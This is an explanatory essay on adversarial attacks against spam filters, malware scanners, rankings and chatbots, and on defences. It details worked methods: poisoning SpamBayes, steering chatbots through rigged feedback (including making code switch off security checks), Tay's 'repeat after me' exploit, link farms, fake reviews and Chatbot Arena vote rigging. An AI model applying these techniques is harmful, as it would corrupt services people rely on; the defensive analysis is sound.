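The fix that worked was to scramble each file's bytes with a secret key before the private model reads them, using one round of a standard cipher that normally applies at least ten. This light scrambling leaves enough of a pattern for a network to learn from, but an attacker without the key can't train a good substitute. An attacker who trained 512 substitutes and changed 50 bytes succeeded against this version only 20% of the time. The scrambling takes less than a millionth of a second per file, and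 Gmail now uses it. An attacker could still evade it by obtaining both the key and the private model, or by running a very large number of tests on Gmail itself.

Nasr and colleagues accept that real attackers have rarely used gradients, and they repeat the usual explanation that another method is nearly always easier. Their own attack was an exception because the public model made the gradient easy to calculate, while disguising malware well enough to fool a specialised scanner is laborious. It is still an attack by researchers, and they don't report any criminal having devised it earlier.

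### Is a more robust model worth the cost?

Two years earlier, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, had argued that most organisations should not pay for robust models at all. Their case rests on a simple calculation. Suppose an ordinary model has accuracy A, a fraction p of the items it judges are adversarial attacks, and a robust model is less accurate by z. Assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model gets attacks wrong only as often as anything else. If all mistakes cost the same, the two models break even when

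z = A × p

If accuracy is 95% and attacks make up 1% of items, the robust model is worth having only if it loses less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. This calculation leaves out the cost of training, which Raff and colleagues say can easily be 100 to 1,000 times higher for a robust model.

By this formula, adversarial training would be worthwhile for Magika only if more than about one file in 50 were an attack of this kind, because training against 10-byte changes lowered its accuracy by two percentage points. If a missed attack did ten times as much damage as an ordinary mistake, the threshold would fall to about one file in 490. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that attacks can do more damage, and note that a loan made in error to an honest customer is easier to recover than one made to a criminal who has moved the money abroad.

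Raff and colleagues recommend cheaper measures first. An operator can make people register with a payment card before using a model, add hand-written rules, or retrain often enough that an attack stops working soon after someone develops it. It can also have people check a random sample of decisions to help estimate p. In one of the paper's cases, criminals in China used stolen photographs and faked video to pass a tax office's face recognition and claimed $77 million with false invoices. The researchers thought fingerprints or in-person registration would have prevented much of this without any change to the face recognition model.

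In another of their eight cases, however, Raff and colleagues considered a more robust model one of the few workable remedies, because Cylance sold its antivirus product to home users and couldn't keep the model out of attackers' reach. Researchers had taken the product apart and found a list that it used to avoid flagging legitimate programs. When they added text from those programs to malware, Cylance classified the malware as harmless. Lowd and Meek had described this good-word attack well over a decade earlier. Raff and colleagues also recommend robust models for governments, banks and companies whose models other businesses build into their own products.

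Their argument is persuasive for an organisation that few people want to deceive, but weaker for a spam filter or a fraud detector, where p isn't fixed because attackers choose how often to attack. If a trick is cheap and works, they will use it more and sell it to others. An operator that measured p before anyone had discovered the trick would conclude that no defence was needed.

Training on disguised examples may also be less of a burden in some settings than in Magika's. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) deals with malicious packages on PyPI, a public library of Python code. The researchers made disguised versions that easily got past the best existing detectors. They then added disguised packages to the training data and got the best results when they used 20% of them. Lowd and Meek used a simple form of the same idea when they retrained their filters on disguised spam, which barely reduced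 accuracy on ordinary mail.

### AI and the labour of evasion

If the hard part of evasion is producing many variations that don't resemble one another, language models could help attackers more than gradient-based methods do. An attacker could use a model to rewrite an advert or a program in a hundred ways without knowing anything about the filter, then send them all and keep whichever get through.

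Some evidence suggests that this has begun with malware. *AI-based malware makes attacks stealthier and more adaptive* (Geller, 2025) reported that Google had found at least five families of malware that use AI to change themselves and hide from defenders. By September 2026, Google was saying that criminals and governments were increasingly using AI to automate and scale up their attacks, according to *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026). In November, Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) described a shift towards autonomous attacks.

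All three accounts depend on Google, which sees many attacks but also sells protection against them, and the November article promotes one of its products. The two from 2026 cover cyberattacks in general, including computer break-ins as well as filter evasion. None of the accounts establishes how much spam or fraud now gets through because of AI, or that attackers have started to use gradients, and attackers have less reason than before to learn the mathematics if a program can do the guessing for them.

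## How do attackers corrupt what a service learns?

Frequent retraining was the only defence Lowd and Meek found effective against disguised spam. But a filter that retrains on its users' mail also learns from mail that attackers send, and from the reports they file if they have accounts. Poisoning attacks use these messages and reports to corrupt what the filter learns. A disguised message gets past a filter once, whereas a poisoned filter keeps making the same mistake until somebody notices and retrains it on clean data.

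Some attackers want the filter to fail for everyone. A spammer might make it block so much legitimate mail that people switch it off. Others want it to make one particular mistake, such as letting through a certain piece of malware or blocking a competitor's messages. They prefer the filter to work normally otherwise, so that nobody investigates.

### Turning ordinary words into signs of spam

In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a free spam filter with over 700,000 downloads, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. They assumed that the attacker could write the text of messages but not the headers, and that the filter would always learn these messages as spam. Because the messages really were spam, more careful labelling wouldn't have helped.

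SpamBayes gives each word a score from 0 to 1:

score = share of spam with the word ÷ (share of spam with the word + share of legitimate mail with the word)

A word equally common in spam and legitimate mail scores 0.5. If the filter has rarely seen a word, it pulls the word's score towards a preset value. To judge a message, it combines the scores of up to 150 words with the most extreme scores, ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6, into a score for the whole message. By default, it labels a message spam if it scores above 0.9, legitimate if it scores 0.15 or less, and "unsure" otherwise.

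The attacker sends messages full of ordinary words. Suppose a filter has learned from 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, then learns from 100 attack messages that contain both words in the table. The figures are invented and leave out the correction for rare words.

| Word | Legitimate mail with the word | Spam with the word, before and after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
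| meeting | 200 | 20, then 120 | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| scaffolding | 20 | 2, then 102 | 0.09 | 0.83 |

Both words start out as equally strong signs of legitimate mail. "Meeting" is common enough to remain a sign of legitimate mail, though a weak one. "Scaffolding" becomes a strong sign of spam, and a builder's emails may contain dozens of words like it.

Nelson and colleagues tried two sources of words for their attack messages, an English dictionary of 98,568 words and a list of the 90,000 most common words in Usenet discussion groups. The Usenet list worked better because it included slang and common misspellings. When 101 attack messages, or 1% of the training mail, were added to 10,000 ordinary ones, the spam filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. The researchers thought most users would then gain nothing from keeping the filter.

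The 1% figure understates the size of the attack because each message was enormous. At 2% of messages, the Usenet attack contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail. At 1%, roughly three-quarters of the text the filter learned from would have come from the attacker. The researchers said an attacker could adapt to a check on message size, but they didn't test this.

An attacker who knows roughly what a message will say can send spam containing its likely words instead of a whole dictionary. In the researchers' example, a contractor who wants a client to miss rival bids sends the client spam containing the names of the rival companies, their products and their staff. They tested the attack on 20 legitimate messages, using 300 attack messages against a mailbox of 5,000. When the attacker guessed only 30% of the words in the target message, the filter's classification changed 60%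 of the time. Twenty targets is a small sample. The victim of such an attack would have little reason to suspect anything, since other mail would mostly arrive as usual.

### False reports

Reporting buttons offer an easier route, because the attacker supplies the label as well as the message. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) wrote that his anti-abuse team at Google had seen some of the most advanced spam groups regularly report huge amounts of spam as "not spam", hoping to shift the boundary that Gmail's filter had learned. There were at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. He doesn't say how much spam, if any, got through as a result.

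Attackers can also aim false reports at innocent people. According to Bursztein, they do this to hurt competitors, take revenge or cover their tracks, and he shows a post from a black-market forum about how to "use Google" to take out a competitor. Some attackers instead buy fake likes for someone else's content so that the service will punish its owner. Bursztein says his team saw "countless cases" of fake engagement on legitimate content, but gives no figures.

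He advises services never to penalize anyone based on reports alone, but to first assess whether the reports are genuine and combine them with other evidence. A wrongful removal harms the victim, and if the service records it as a confirmed case of abuse, the next classifier will also learn that accounts like the victim's are abusive.

### What Tay learned

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a teenage girl, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. The company withdrew it about 16 hours later, after it had posted about 96,000 tweets, including some that praised Hitler and denied the Holocaust. Tay is probably the best-known example of users corrupting a system that learns from them, but it is unclear how much Tay learned from its users.

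Microsoft itself encouraged the idea. Before the launch, one of its researchers said, "The more you talk to her the smarter she gets", according to BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi*. Afterwards, Ingram (2016) in *Fortune* quoted a company statement that said, "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate."

If a user wrote "repeat after me", Tay would repeat whatever came next. The Verge looked through Tay's tweets and found that many of the nastiest were produced this way, according to its report in the AI Incident Database. In one exchange that BuzzFeed News reproduced, Tay declined to make an anti-Semitic remark, so the user tried "repeat after me" instead. Repeating a sentence on command isn't poisoning, because it needn't change how the bot answers anyone else.

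Other offensive tweets were not repetitions. When someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered that it was made up. BuzzFeed News and IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft's Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) both state that Tay had also learned from its abusers. It may have, but such replies could equally have come from text that Microsoft collected before the launch. Microsoft declined to tell NPR (2016) how it had written Tay's algorithm. The repeat function produced many of the worst tweets, but how many came from learning, if any, isn't publicly known.

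### Votes on a chatbot's answers

Companies that run chatbots now often retrain their models on users' reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training on the "love" reactions people gave to answers from Meta's AI chatbot. Only about 0.1% of messages received one, so an attacker who reacted to every message would supply as many reactions as about 1,000 ordinary users with the same number of messages each. The researchers didn't filter these data heavily, but they also used measures of helpfulness and safety that didn't depend on users' reactions.

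*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) shows that users can teach a chatbot falsehoods by voting on its answers, even though they can't write those answers. The attacker tells the model to flip a coin and state a falsehood if it lands heads or the truth if it lands tails, then votes for the falsehood whenever it appears. The coin flip makes the falsehood appear only some of the time, which is necessary because an attacker can't reward an answer the model never gives, and rewarding one it always gives changes little.

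The team tested this on small open models, mainly Zephyr-7B. In one experiment, the attacker supplied a tenth of 2,000 rated answers to make the model treat an invented animal called a "wag" as real. Before the attack, the model chose a false statement about wags over a true one 5% of the time. Afterwards, it did so 65% of the time if the attacker had added "What is a Wag?" to the coin-flip prompt. With fake financial news, the success rate was 73% with 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, compared with 34% without poison.

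The model was harder to corrupt when it answered in its own words. In tests with up to 5,000 rated answers, as many as 40% of them poisoned, it went back to its earlier answers about both wags and the news. Even when half of 10,000 rated answers were poisoned, only 16% of the answers it wrote reflected the poisoning. Code was an exception. With just 200 poisoned examples, 60% of the model's solutions switched off a security check on the websites they connected to. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to teach it a new "fact".

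These models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, which may also have safeguards that the team couldn't test. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) mentions research on human-feedback training in which the amount of poisoned data needed may have been impractical. But feedback can be unhelpful even without a planned attack. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) cites real chat logs in which a user praised a model for answers that broke its safety rules.

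Searches found no documented case from 2025 or 2026 of attackers poisoning a live service through user feedback, although companies have little reason to publicise one. The nearest case involved a Reddit group devoted to feeding AI systems false information. According to AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026), such groups once used posts written for AI systems to make DuckDuckGo's AI search summary report that Donald Trump had died of rabies. The summary may have drawn on those posts without any model having been retrained.

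### Defences, and what a patient attacker can still do

A service can give more weight to reporters who have been right before. Suppose a report from a new account counts as 0.01, and one from a user whose reports moderators nearly always uphold counts as 0.9. A thousand new accounts would then have about as much influence as 11 trusted users. But an attacker can earn trust by reporting real spam for a few months, including spam from the attacker's own accounts, and then use every account to report one target. Compromised accounts may already have good records. The service also needs to check reports independently, because if it only rewards agreement with other reporters, the attacker's accounts can gain weight by filing matching reports.

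Another defence is to limit the influence of any one source. Bursztein suggests capping how many training examples each user can contribute, or giving less weight to each further report from the same user. He also warns against letting a few network addresses supply much of the data. If each account could contribute ten reports, an attacker would need 10,000 accounts to file 100,000 false reports. At 10 cents an account, that would cost $1,000, which might deter someone with a grudge but not a successful spammer. Capping the attacker's share of the data may also help little if the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, as it did in the chatbot experiments.

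Nelson and colleagues proposed testing each message before learning from it, a method they called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI). They trained a small filter on 20 messages, with and without the suspect message, and compared the mistakes each version made on 50 others. They averaged the results over five different samples. Every dictionary attack message made the filter misclassify at least 6.8 more legitimate messages on average, while no ordinary spam message added more than 4.4 such errors. A threshold between those figures caught every attack message and rejected none of the 120 ordinary spam messages in the test.

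RONI failed against the focused attack, however, because a message designed to block next month's bid doesn't make the filter visibly worse at classifying the mail already in the sample. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) points out that an attacker may also get past RONI with examples that do little harm individually but cause mistakes when the filter learns from all of them. The method needs a sizeable set of clean examples, and it takes a lot of computing because it trains extra classifiers for every message it checks. Looking for unusual examples takes less computing, but *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) notes that such defences struggle with mislabelled data, because a false report on an ordinary message doesn't look unusual.

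Finally, just before release, engineers can run the new model alongside the old one on the same live traffic, without acting on the new model's decisions, and see where the two disagree. Bursztein also recommends a "golden dataset", a curated set of attacks and normal content that every new model must classify correctly, but this can only reveal mistakes on the kinds of item it contains. In the chatbot experiments, scores on a general knowledge test barely changed after the attack, so a golden dataset of such questions would not have revealed it.

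A patient attacker can also keep each change too small to raise an alarm. If engineers investigate only when a new model disagrees with the previous one on more than 1% of messages, an attacker who changes the results for another 0.4% each week could affect about a fifth of messages within a year. *The Like Trap* (2026) tested a gradual attack on a simulated feed that recommended posts similar to those its users had liked, with AI models playing the users. The attacker's posts came in five stages. Posts from the first two collected many likes in the first 100 rounds, and those from the final stage appeared mainly after that. Engineers could spot slow drift more easily if they also compared each new model with a year-old version. But honest users' mail also changes over a year, so they would have to work out which differences came from an attacker.

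## How do attackers push items up or down a ranking?

A ranking service can't judge every restaurant or song itself, so it relies on what other people do. Search engines treat a link to a page as a recommendation, music services treat plays as a sign that people like a song, and shops rank products partly by their reviews. An attacker can fake all of these. Faking links takes only web pages, and faking plays, votes and reviews takes only accounts, which often cost a few cents each.

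### A web page that recommends itself

Google built its search engine on PageRank, a formula that scores a page highly if other high-scoring pages link to it. On a web of N pages, the score of page p is

r(p) = α × Σ [r(q) ÷ ω(q)] + (1 − α) ÷ N

The sum covers every page q that links to p, and ω(q) is the number of links on q. The constant α is usually 0.85, so each page passes on 85% of its score, split equally among the pages it links to. Every page also receives a small fixed amount.

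Multiplying all the scores by N makes them easier to read without changing their order, and the fixed amount becomes 0.15. Suppose page A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A. A shop's page has no links to or from any other page. The shop's owner then creates three pages that link to the shop, and links the shop back to each of them.

| Page | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
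| A | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| B | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| C | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| Shop | 0.15 | 1.92 |
| Each invented page | – | 0.69 |

The shop goes from last place to first without any links from real pages. Each invented page starts with a score of 0.15 and passes most of it to the shop. The shop links back to the invented pages, which keeps the score circulating within the ring. Without those links back, the shop would score only 0.53. Each extra invented page would add 0.46 to the shop's score, so the attacker is limited only by how many pages they can make.

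### Starting from pages that people have checked

The ring works because every page gets a fixed amount of score, even a worthless one. *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) proposed giving that amount only to "seed" pages that a person had checked and approved. This score, called trust, then spreads along links by the same formula. If A were the only seed in the example, B and C would still receive trust, but the shop and its invented pages would score zero because no chain of links leads from A to any of them. The method relies on good pages seldom linking to bad ones.

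The researchers tested TrustRank on 31 million sites from the AltaVista search engine. Gyöngyi examined 1,250 candidate seeds, chosen because their links led to many other sites, and approved 178. The team sorted all the sites by PageRank into 20 groups, each with 5% of the total score, and checked a sample from every group. Almost 20% of the sites in the second-highest group were spam, as were about half of those in the ninth and tenth. When sorted by TrustRank instead, the top five groups contained virtually no spam. Gyöngyi judged both the seeds and the test sites, which could have biased the results, although the gap is large.

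TrustRank can't identify a good page that nobody links to. More than a third of the sites in the test had no incoming links, so they scored zero. It also fails when a spammer gets a good page to link to a bad one. To do this, spammers post links on message boards or build a "honey pot", a site that offers something useful, such as copies of software manuals, along with hidden links to spam. In the paper's seven-page example, a bad page with one link from a good page scored 0.13, while one of the good pages scored 0.12.

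Wu, Goel and Davison showed in *Topical TrustRank* that the method favours subjects with many seeds. If there are more seeds about sport than about image processing, a spam page that fools a few sports sites may outrank a good page about image processing. Calculating trust separately for each subject reduced spam among the top-ranked sites by up to 43%. They also warned that a spammer may buy a seed's expired web address, along with the trust attached to it.

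### Buying and renting a reputation

Twenty years after TrustRank, attackers were still buying expired web addresses to exploit their existing rankings. Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) announced new rules against this and two other practices. Google's current spam policies give the example of casino content on a former elementary school's site.

The second rule covers "scaled content abuse", producing many pages of little value to readers, mainly to manipulate rankings. It applies no matter how the pages are made, so a site can publish text written by AI but can't use AI to produce thousands of pages that add nothing.

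The third rule concerns sites that rent out their reputation. A medical site might host another company's page about the "best casinos", which ranks higher there than it would on its own. Sponsored content is acceptable if the site publishes it for its readers, so Google's reviewers have to judge why the site published a page. They check, for example, whether the page names an author, whether it matches the rest of the site and whether its text appears elsewhere.

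News publishers objected that sponsored sections were a normal source of income and that a penalty could remove one from search almost overnight. The European Commission opened an investigation in November 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* that Google stopped applying these manual penalties to results shown in the European Economic Area from 30 August 2026. In those results, Google may instead rank a sponsored section separately from the rest of the site, so the section can lose the advantage it got from the site without also being penalized. The manual penalties still apply elsewhere.

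### Fake reviews and copied tastes

Suppose a product has 100 reviews that average two stars, and the seller wants an average of four. The seller could add 200 fake five-star reviews, but a sudden run of perfect scores would look suspicious. Mixing in some lower ratings, so that the fakes average 4.5 stars, would look more natural but would take 400 fake reviews.

Ge, Ma and colleagues (2018) studied this trade-off in *Securing Behavior-based Opinion Spam Detection*, using products and restaurants with long review histories on Amazon and Yelp. Detectors look for signs such as a jump in the number of reviews, a sudden change in the average rating, or a mix of ratings unlike the product's usual one. The team wrote a program that plans fake reviews to avoid these signs. It picks the mix of ratings closest to the usual one that still raises the average, and it keeps each rise close to what a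 forecast would predict. In general, a spammer couldn't avoid many of the signs at once, but a few kinds of campaign evaded all of them. Retraining a detector on a variety of these planned attacks made it more accurate. The study is weaker evidence of how spammers behave in practice than of what they could do, because real examples of such careful campaigns are scarce.

Fake ratings can also target particular customers. Some recommenders suggest things that people with similar ratings have liked. In this invented example, a service predicts Ann's rating of a new film by averaging the ratings it got from everyone whose ratings of the other three films are all within one star of hers.

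| User | Film 1 | Film 2 | Film 3 | New film |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 5 | 4 | 1 | ? |
| Ben | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Cara | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Fake profile 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Fake profile 2 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |

The service predicts two stars without the fake profiles, because only Ben matches Ann, and four stars with them. If the fake profiles gave the new film one star instead, the prediction would fall to 1.3, which would benefit a rival studio.

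The attacker doesn't need to know anything about Ann, because fake profiles that give popular films their usual ratings will resemble many customers at once. New and obscure items are the easiest to manipulate because they have few honest ratings. If 50 people like Ben had already given the film two stars, the two fake profiles would raise the prediction only to about 2.1.

### Fake listeners

Fake plays can earn money directly, because music services pay royalties according to how often people play each song. On 6 October 2026 a federal judge in New York sentenced Michael Smith, of North Carolina, to 18 months in prison for collecting royalties this way. He had pleaded guilty in March to conspiracy to commit wire fraud, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026).

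From 2017 to 2024, Smith used thousands of fake accounts to play songs he owned, most of them made with AI (Cowen, 2026, *Music Streaming Fraudster Gets 18 Months in Prison*). *Man used AI songs and 10,000 bots to collect $8M* (Compton, 2026) puts the royalties at more than $8 million and the number of accounts at up to 10,000 at a time. The accounts produced 80.9 million plays in one month of 2023, according to WSOC-TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026). Even with 10,000 accounts running, each would have averaged about 270 plays a day, or one every five minutes.

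AI is useful in such a scheme because it can supply many songs. People would notice if one unknown song received 80.9 million plays in a month, but the same plays spread over 100,000 songs would come to only about 800 each.

Deezer, a French music service, was receiving about 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day by July 2026, according to PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket*. Such tracks accounted for only 1–3% of plays, but Deezer estimated that up to 85% of their plays in 2025 were fraudulent. If both figures held at the same time, fraudulent plays of AI music would make up at most about 2.5% of all plays. Deezer already excluded these plays from its royalty calculations, and it has now begun to delete the tracks involved. It has also kept more than 42 million AI tracks out of its recommendations, according to *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel,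 2026). All these figures come from Deezer's own detectors, so they leave out any fraud the detectors missed.

### Rigging votes on AI models

Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard of AI models, ought to be harder to rig because voters don't know which models they are judging. A user types a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the user votes for the better answer before the site names the models.

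Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, showed that voters could get round the models' anonymity. Asking "Who are you?" revealed a model's family more than 90% of the time, but the site already discarded votes when an answer contained a model's name. The team therefore collected 50 answers from each model to the same prompt and trained a simple classifier on the words in those answers. With the best prompts, such as mathematics problems or questions in languages other than English, the classifier recognised most target models with over 95% accuracy.

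The researchers then simulated an attack using a record of 1.7 million real votes. The attacker sent prompts and voted for the target model whenever the classifier recognised it.

| Target model's rise | Votes needed | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The attacker needed far more prompts than votes because the site chose models at random, so the target seldom appeared. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found a use for the other prompts. The leaderboard calculates all the scores together, so that the difference between two models' scores r predicts how often one beats the other:

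chance that i beats j = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ))

An attacker can also move the target by voting between two other models. If the target has often beaten model A, a vote for A over B makes those wins count for more. In a simulation where the attacker always knew the models' names, 20,000 rigged votes of this kind raised the target by about ten places on average. Voting only when the target appeared raised it by four places.

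A few votes can change a ranking because models' scores can be very close. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that removing 0.003% of the votes could change the order at the top. Both rigging studies tested their attacks on copies of the leaderboard, and Chatbot Arena told Huang's team that it knew of no real attempts.

### What makes rigging expensive

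Huang and colleagues estimated that the attack would cost about $440 on a site with no defences, nearly all of it for building the classifier. (Chatbot Arena already had some defences, such as bot detection.) They expressed the total as

cost = (N ÷ m) × price of an account + N × cost per prompt + cost of the classifier

where N is the number of prompts and m is the number that each account can send. Requiring people to log in raises the price of an account, and limiting how often they vote lowers m. Suppose an account costs 10 cents and can send 20 prompts, and each prompt requires a CAPTCHA that costs a tenth of a cent to solve. Moving a model from second place to first would then cost $225 for accounts, $45 for CAPTCHAs and $440 for the classifier, or $710 in all. That is still cheap publicity for an AI company.

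Ignoring votes on repeated prompts looks much more effective. Huang and colleagues assumed that the attacker would then have to train a classifier for every prompt, at about $2.20 each, or $99,000 for 45,000 prompts. But the classifier that Min and colleagues built also worked on prompts it hadn't seen, so the real cost could be far lower. A company promoting its own model could avoid most of the cost by recording the model's answers.

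Both teams also tried to identify attackers by comparing their votes with those of ordinary users. This caught attackers who voted at random whenever the target didn't appear, but they could avoid detection by voting in line with the public ranking instead. Huang and colleagues suggested publishing slightly inaccurate scores, so that anyone who followed them too closely would stand out. More inaccuracy exposed more attackers but made the leaderboard less useful. Min and colleagues found that an attacker who cast about 20% of votes normally could cut the detection rate to 20% and keep more than 85% of the gain in rank.

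Another defence is to discard surprising votes. When Min and colleagues threw out every vote against a model that should have won more than 70% of the time, their best attacks still raised the target by six or seven places. This filter also removes honest votes, since a model with a 70% chance of winning should lose three times in ten.

### When an AI system reads the results

An AI search service typically uses an ordinary search ranking to find pages, then has a language model write an answer from them. An attacker can try to push a page up the ranking, or word it so that the model will repeat its claims. A reader can compare ten search results, but a written answer may depend on one or two pages, especially when few people have written about the subject. Google's spam policies now cover attempts to manipulate the AI answers in its search results.

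The false report of Donald Trump's death in DuckDuckGo's AI summary suggests that planted posts can work, but one case isn't enough to tell how often they do. AI systems that recommend products may be similarly vulnerable because they compare items using text that sellers can write. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* cites research showing that people can systematically game AI models that act as judges.

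### Ignoring fake signals instead of punishing

Services can limit how much each account's votes and plays count and give more weight to trusted accounts. These defenses work much as they do for abuse reports and have the same weaknesses. Weighting by trust also gives honest newcomers little influence over the ranking.

A service can also wait before counting a vote. In the NATO-accredited centre's test, after five weeks platforms had removed, on average, half the accounts that delivered fake engagement. A service that waited that long to count likes could have ignored those from the removed accounts. A five-week delay might suit a restaurant's rating, but it would ruin a news feed.

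Finally, a service can discount or ignore signals it suspects are fake. This is often safer than punishing whoever seems to benefit. Suppose a search engine demotes any page with 1,000 spam links, and that many links cost $50. Anyone could then push a competitor's page down for $50. If the search engine ignores the links instead, the attacker wastes the money whether the links point to their own page or a competitor's. The search engine still has to recognise fake links, but it doesn't have to find out who bought them. The same reasoning applies when attackers buy fake likes for other people's posts to get them punished.

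Attackers also learn less when a service quietly ignores fake signals. A seller who buys 1,000 fake reviews and receives a warning knows that the service detected them, and can try another supplier. If the reviews stay visible but don't affect the ranking, the seller may take longer to notice and may keep buying more. But customers may still believe the visible reviews, so this approach suits fake plays and links better than written reviews.

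However, if a service only discounts fake plays, an attacker who fails loses just the price of the fakes. If 1,000 fake plays cost $1 and would earn $3 in royalties, the attacker profits whenever the service counts more than a third of them. Withholding all of the attacker's royalties or going to the police would be a stronger deterrent, but either requires evidence of who was responsible. Smith was a clear case because he both owned the songs and ran the accounts that played them. The music industry welcomed his eighteen-month prison sentence, although prosecutors had wanted closer to four years (Cooke, 2026, *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster*).

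## How does a large platform check every action as it happens?

Capping votes, weighing abuse reports and ignoring fake likes all require a service to check each action as it arrives. In March 2011, Facebook's software did this 25 billion times a day, according to Stein and colleagues. It averaged about 290,000 checks a second and peaked at 650,000. About a fifth of the actions wrote data, such as a message or a comment, and the rest only read data. When a user had to wait for the result, the check took less than 50 milliseconds, so the site still felt responsive.

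### One message, step by step

Suppose someone sends a message containing a link. The system starts with a few basic features, such as the text and the sender. It then runs every policy that applies to messages. A policy is a hand-written rule that can use classifier scores as well as simple facts. One policy in the paper moves a message to the recipient's spam folder if all three of these conditions hold:

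- The message contains at least one link.
- A classifier for fake accounts gives a score above 0.41.
- A classifier for bad links gives a score above 0.74.

To calculate the scores, the system fetches more features, many of which combine simpler ones. Examples include the highest spam score of any website mentioned in the text and the number of pages that both sender and recipient have liked. If the account scores 0.5 and the link scores 0.9, the message goes to the spam folder. If the link scores only 0.6, this policy lets the message through, whatever the account's score.

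Some policies block the action, require the user to pass a challenge, or disable the account. A policy can also exempt a small holdout group so that engineers can see what would have happened without the policy. Keeping policies separate from classifiers lets the company treat the same score differently in different regions without retraining the classifiers.

Engineers could add features, policies and classifiers while the system was running. Previously, to add a feature, they had to write new code and install it on thousands of machines, which slowed their response to attacks.

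### What the system remembers

After handling the message, the system updates its records, which supply features for judging later actions. Three "feature loops" make these updates at different speeds.

| Loop | What it calculates | Delay | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner | Simple counts | 10–15 milliseconds | How often people posted a link in the past hour |
| Middle | More complex calculations on the stream of recent actions | 5–10 seconds | Updated information about a link or network address |
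| Outer | Totals across all of a day's actions | Up to a day | How many different people posted a link |

Stein and colleagues thought the slower features would be harder to evade because they draw on more data. A spammer can stay under an hourly limit by posting more slowly. But if 20 accounts have posted the same link 10,000 times, the spammer would need thousands more accounts to make the link look popular.

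However, an attack that lasts less than a day may end before the daily features reflect it. Spammers can also keep switching to cheap new web addresses. The fast counts are easier to evade, but they are the only ones available in the first few seconds.

### The attack cycle

Stein and colleagues divided the contest into four phases that repeat indefinitely. The defender tries to shorten the first two and lengthen the last two.

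| Phase | What is happening | Who has the upper hand | What the defender can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Nobody has noticed the attack | Attacker | Collect better user reports and look for unusual behaviour |
| Detect | The defender has noticed but is still preparing a response | Attacker | Build and load new classifiers faster |
| Defence | The response works and the attacker hasn't noticed | Defender | Hide the response |
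| Mutate | The attacker is looking for a way round it | Defender | Use features that are costly to change |

The paper follows one phishing attack through this cycle. The attackers began by using a small set of accounts to send messages linking to a page that stole passwords. They used each stolen account to send more messages, so the attack grew exponentially. The system detected the attack in the eighth hour and immediately started blocking messages. Over the following hours it improved the response and returned accounts to their owners, which left the attackers with fewer accounts to send from.

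If such an attack doubled every hour, detecting it in the sixth hour instead of the eighth would cut the number of stolen accounts by three-quarters. The example explains why the engineers cared so much about speed, but one chosen case can't show how quickly Facebook usually detected attacks.

### Features that cost attackers money

An earlier group of phishers used predictable subject lines, which made their messages easy to filter. They responded by disguising the messages with added punctuation, formatting code and images. Facebook then added features based on users' spam reports, network addresses and these disguises. Rewording a message takes almost no effort, but the phishers needed botnets (networks of hacked computers) or proxies (other machines that relay traffic) to change their network addresses.

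Engineers usually choose features by how much they improve accuracy. Stein and colleagues argued that engineers facing attackers should also consider how hard each feature is for the attacker to change. Suppose a text pattern catches 95% of an attack's messages but the attacker rewrites them after two hours, while a feature based on network addresses catches 70% and works for five days. If the attacker sends messages at a steady rate, the text pattern stops less than 2% of them over the five days, even though a test in the first two hours would have favoured it.

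Features that are hard for attackers to manipulate eventually become easier to manipulate. Facebook's early phishing classifiers relied heavily on network addresses and on how far apart successive logins were, until attackers began routing their logins through proxies and botnets.

### Is a rough filter today better than a good one tomorrow?

Stein and colleagues claimed that it is better to act while an attack affects 1,000 users, using a filter with a 2% false positive rate, than to wait a day for a filter with a 1% rate and let the attack reach 100,000. The figures are hypothetical, and the claim leaves out how many legitimate messages the filter checks. The number of false positives depends on that volume, not on the size of the attack.

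Suppose the rough filter stops the attack completely and a better one replaces it tomorrow. Using the rough filter today protects 99,000 people but wrongly flags 2% of a day's legitimate messages.

| Legitimate messages checked that day | Wrongly flagged | People protected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 20,000 | 99,000 |
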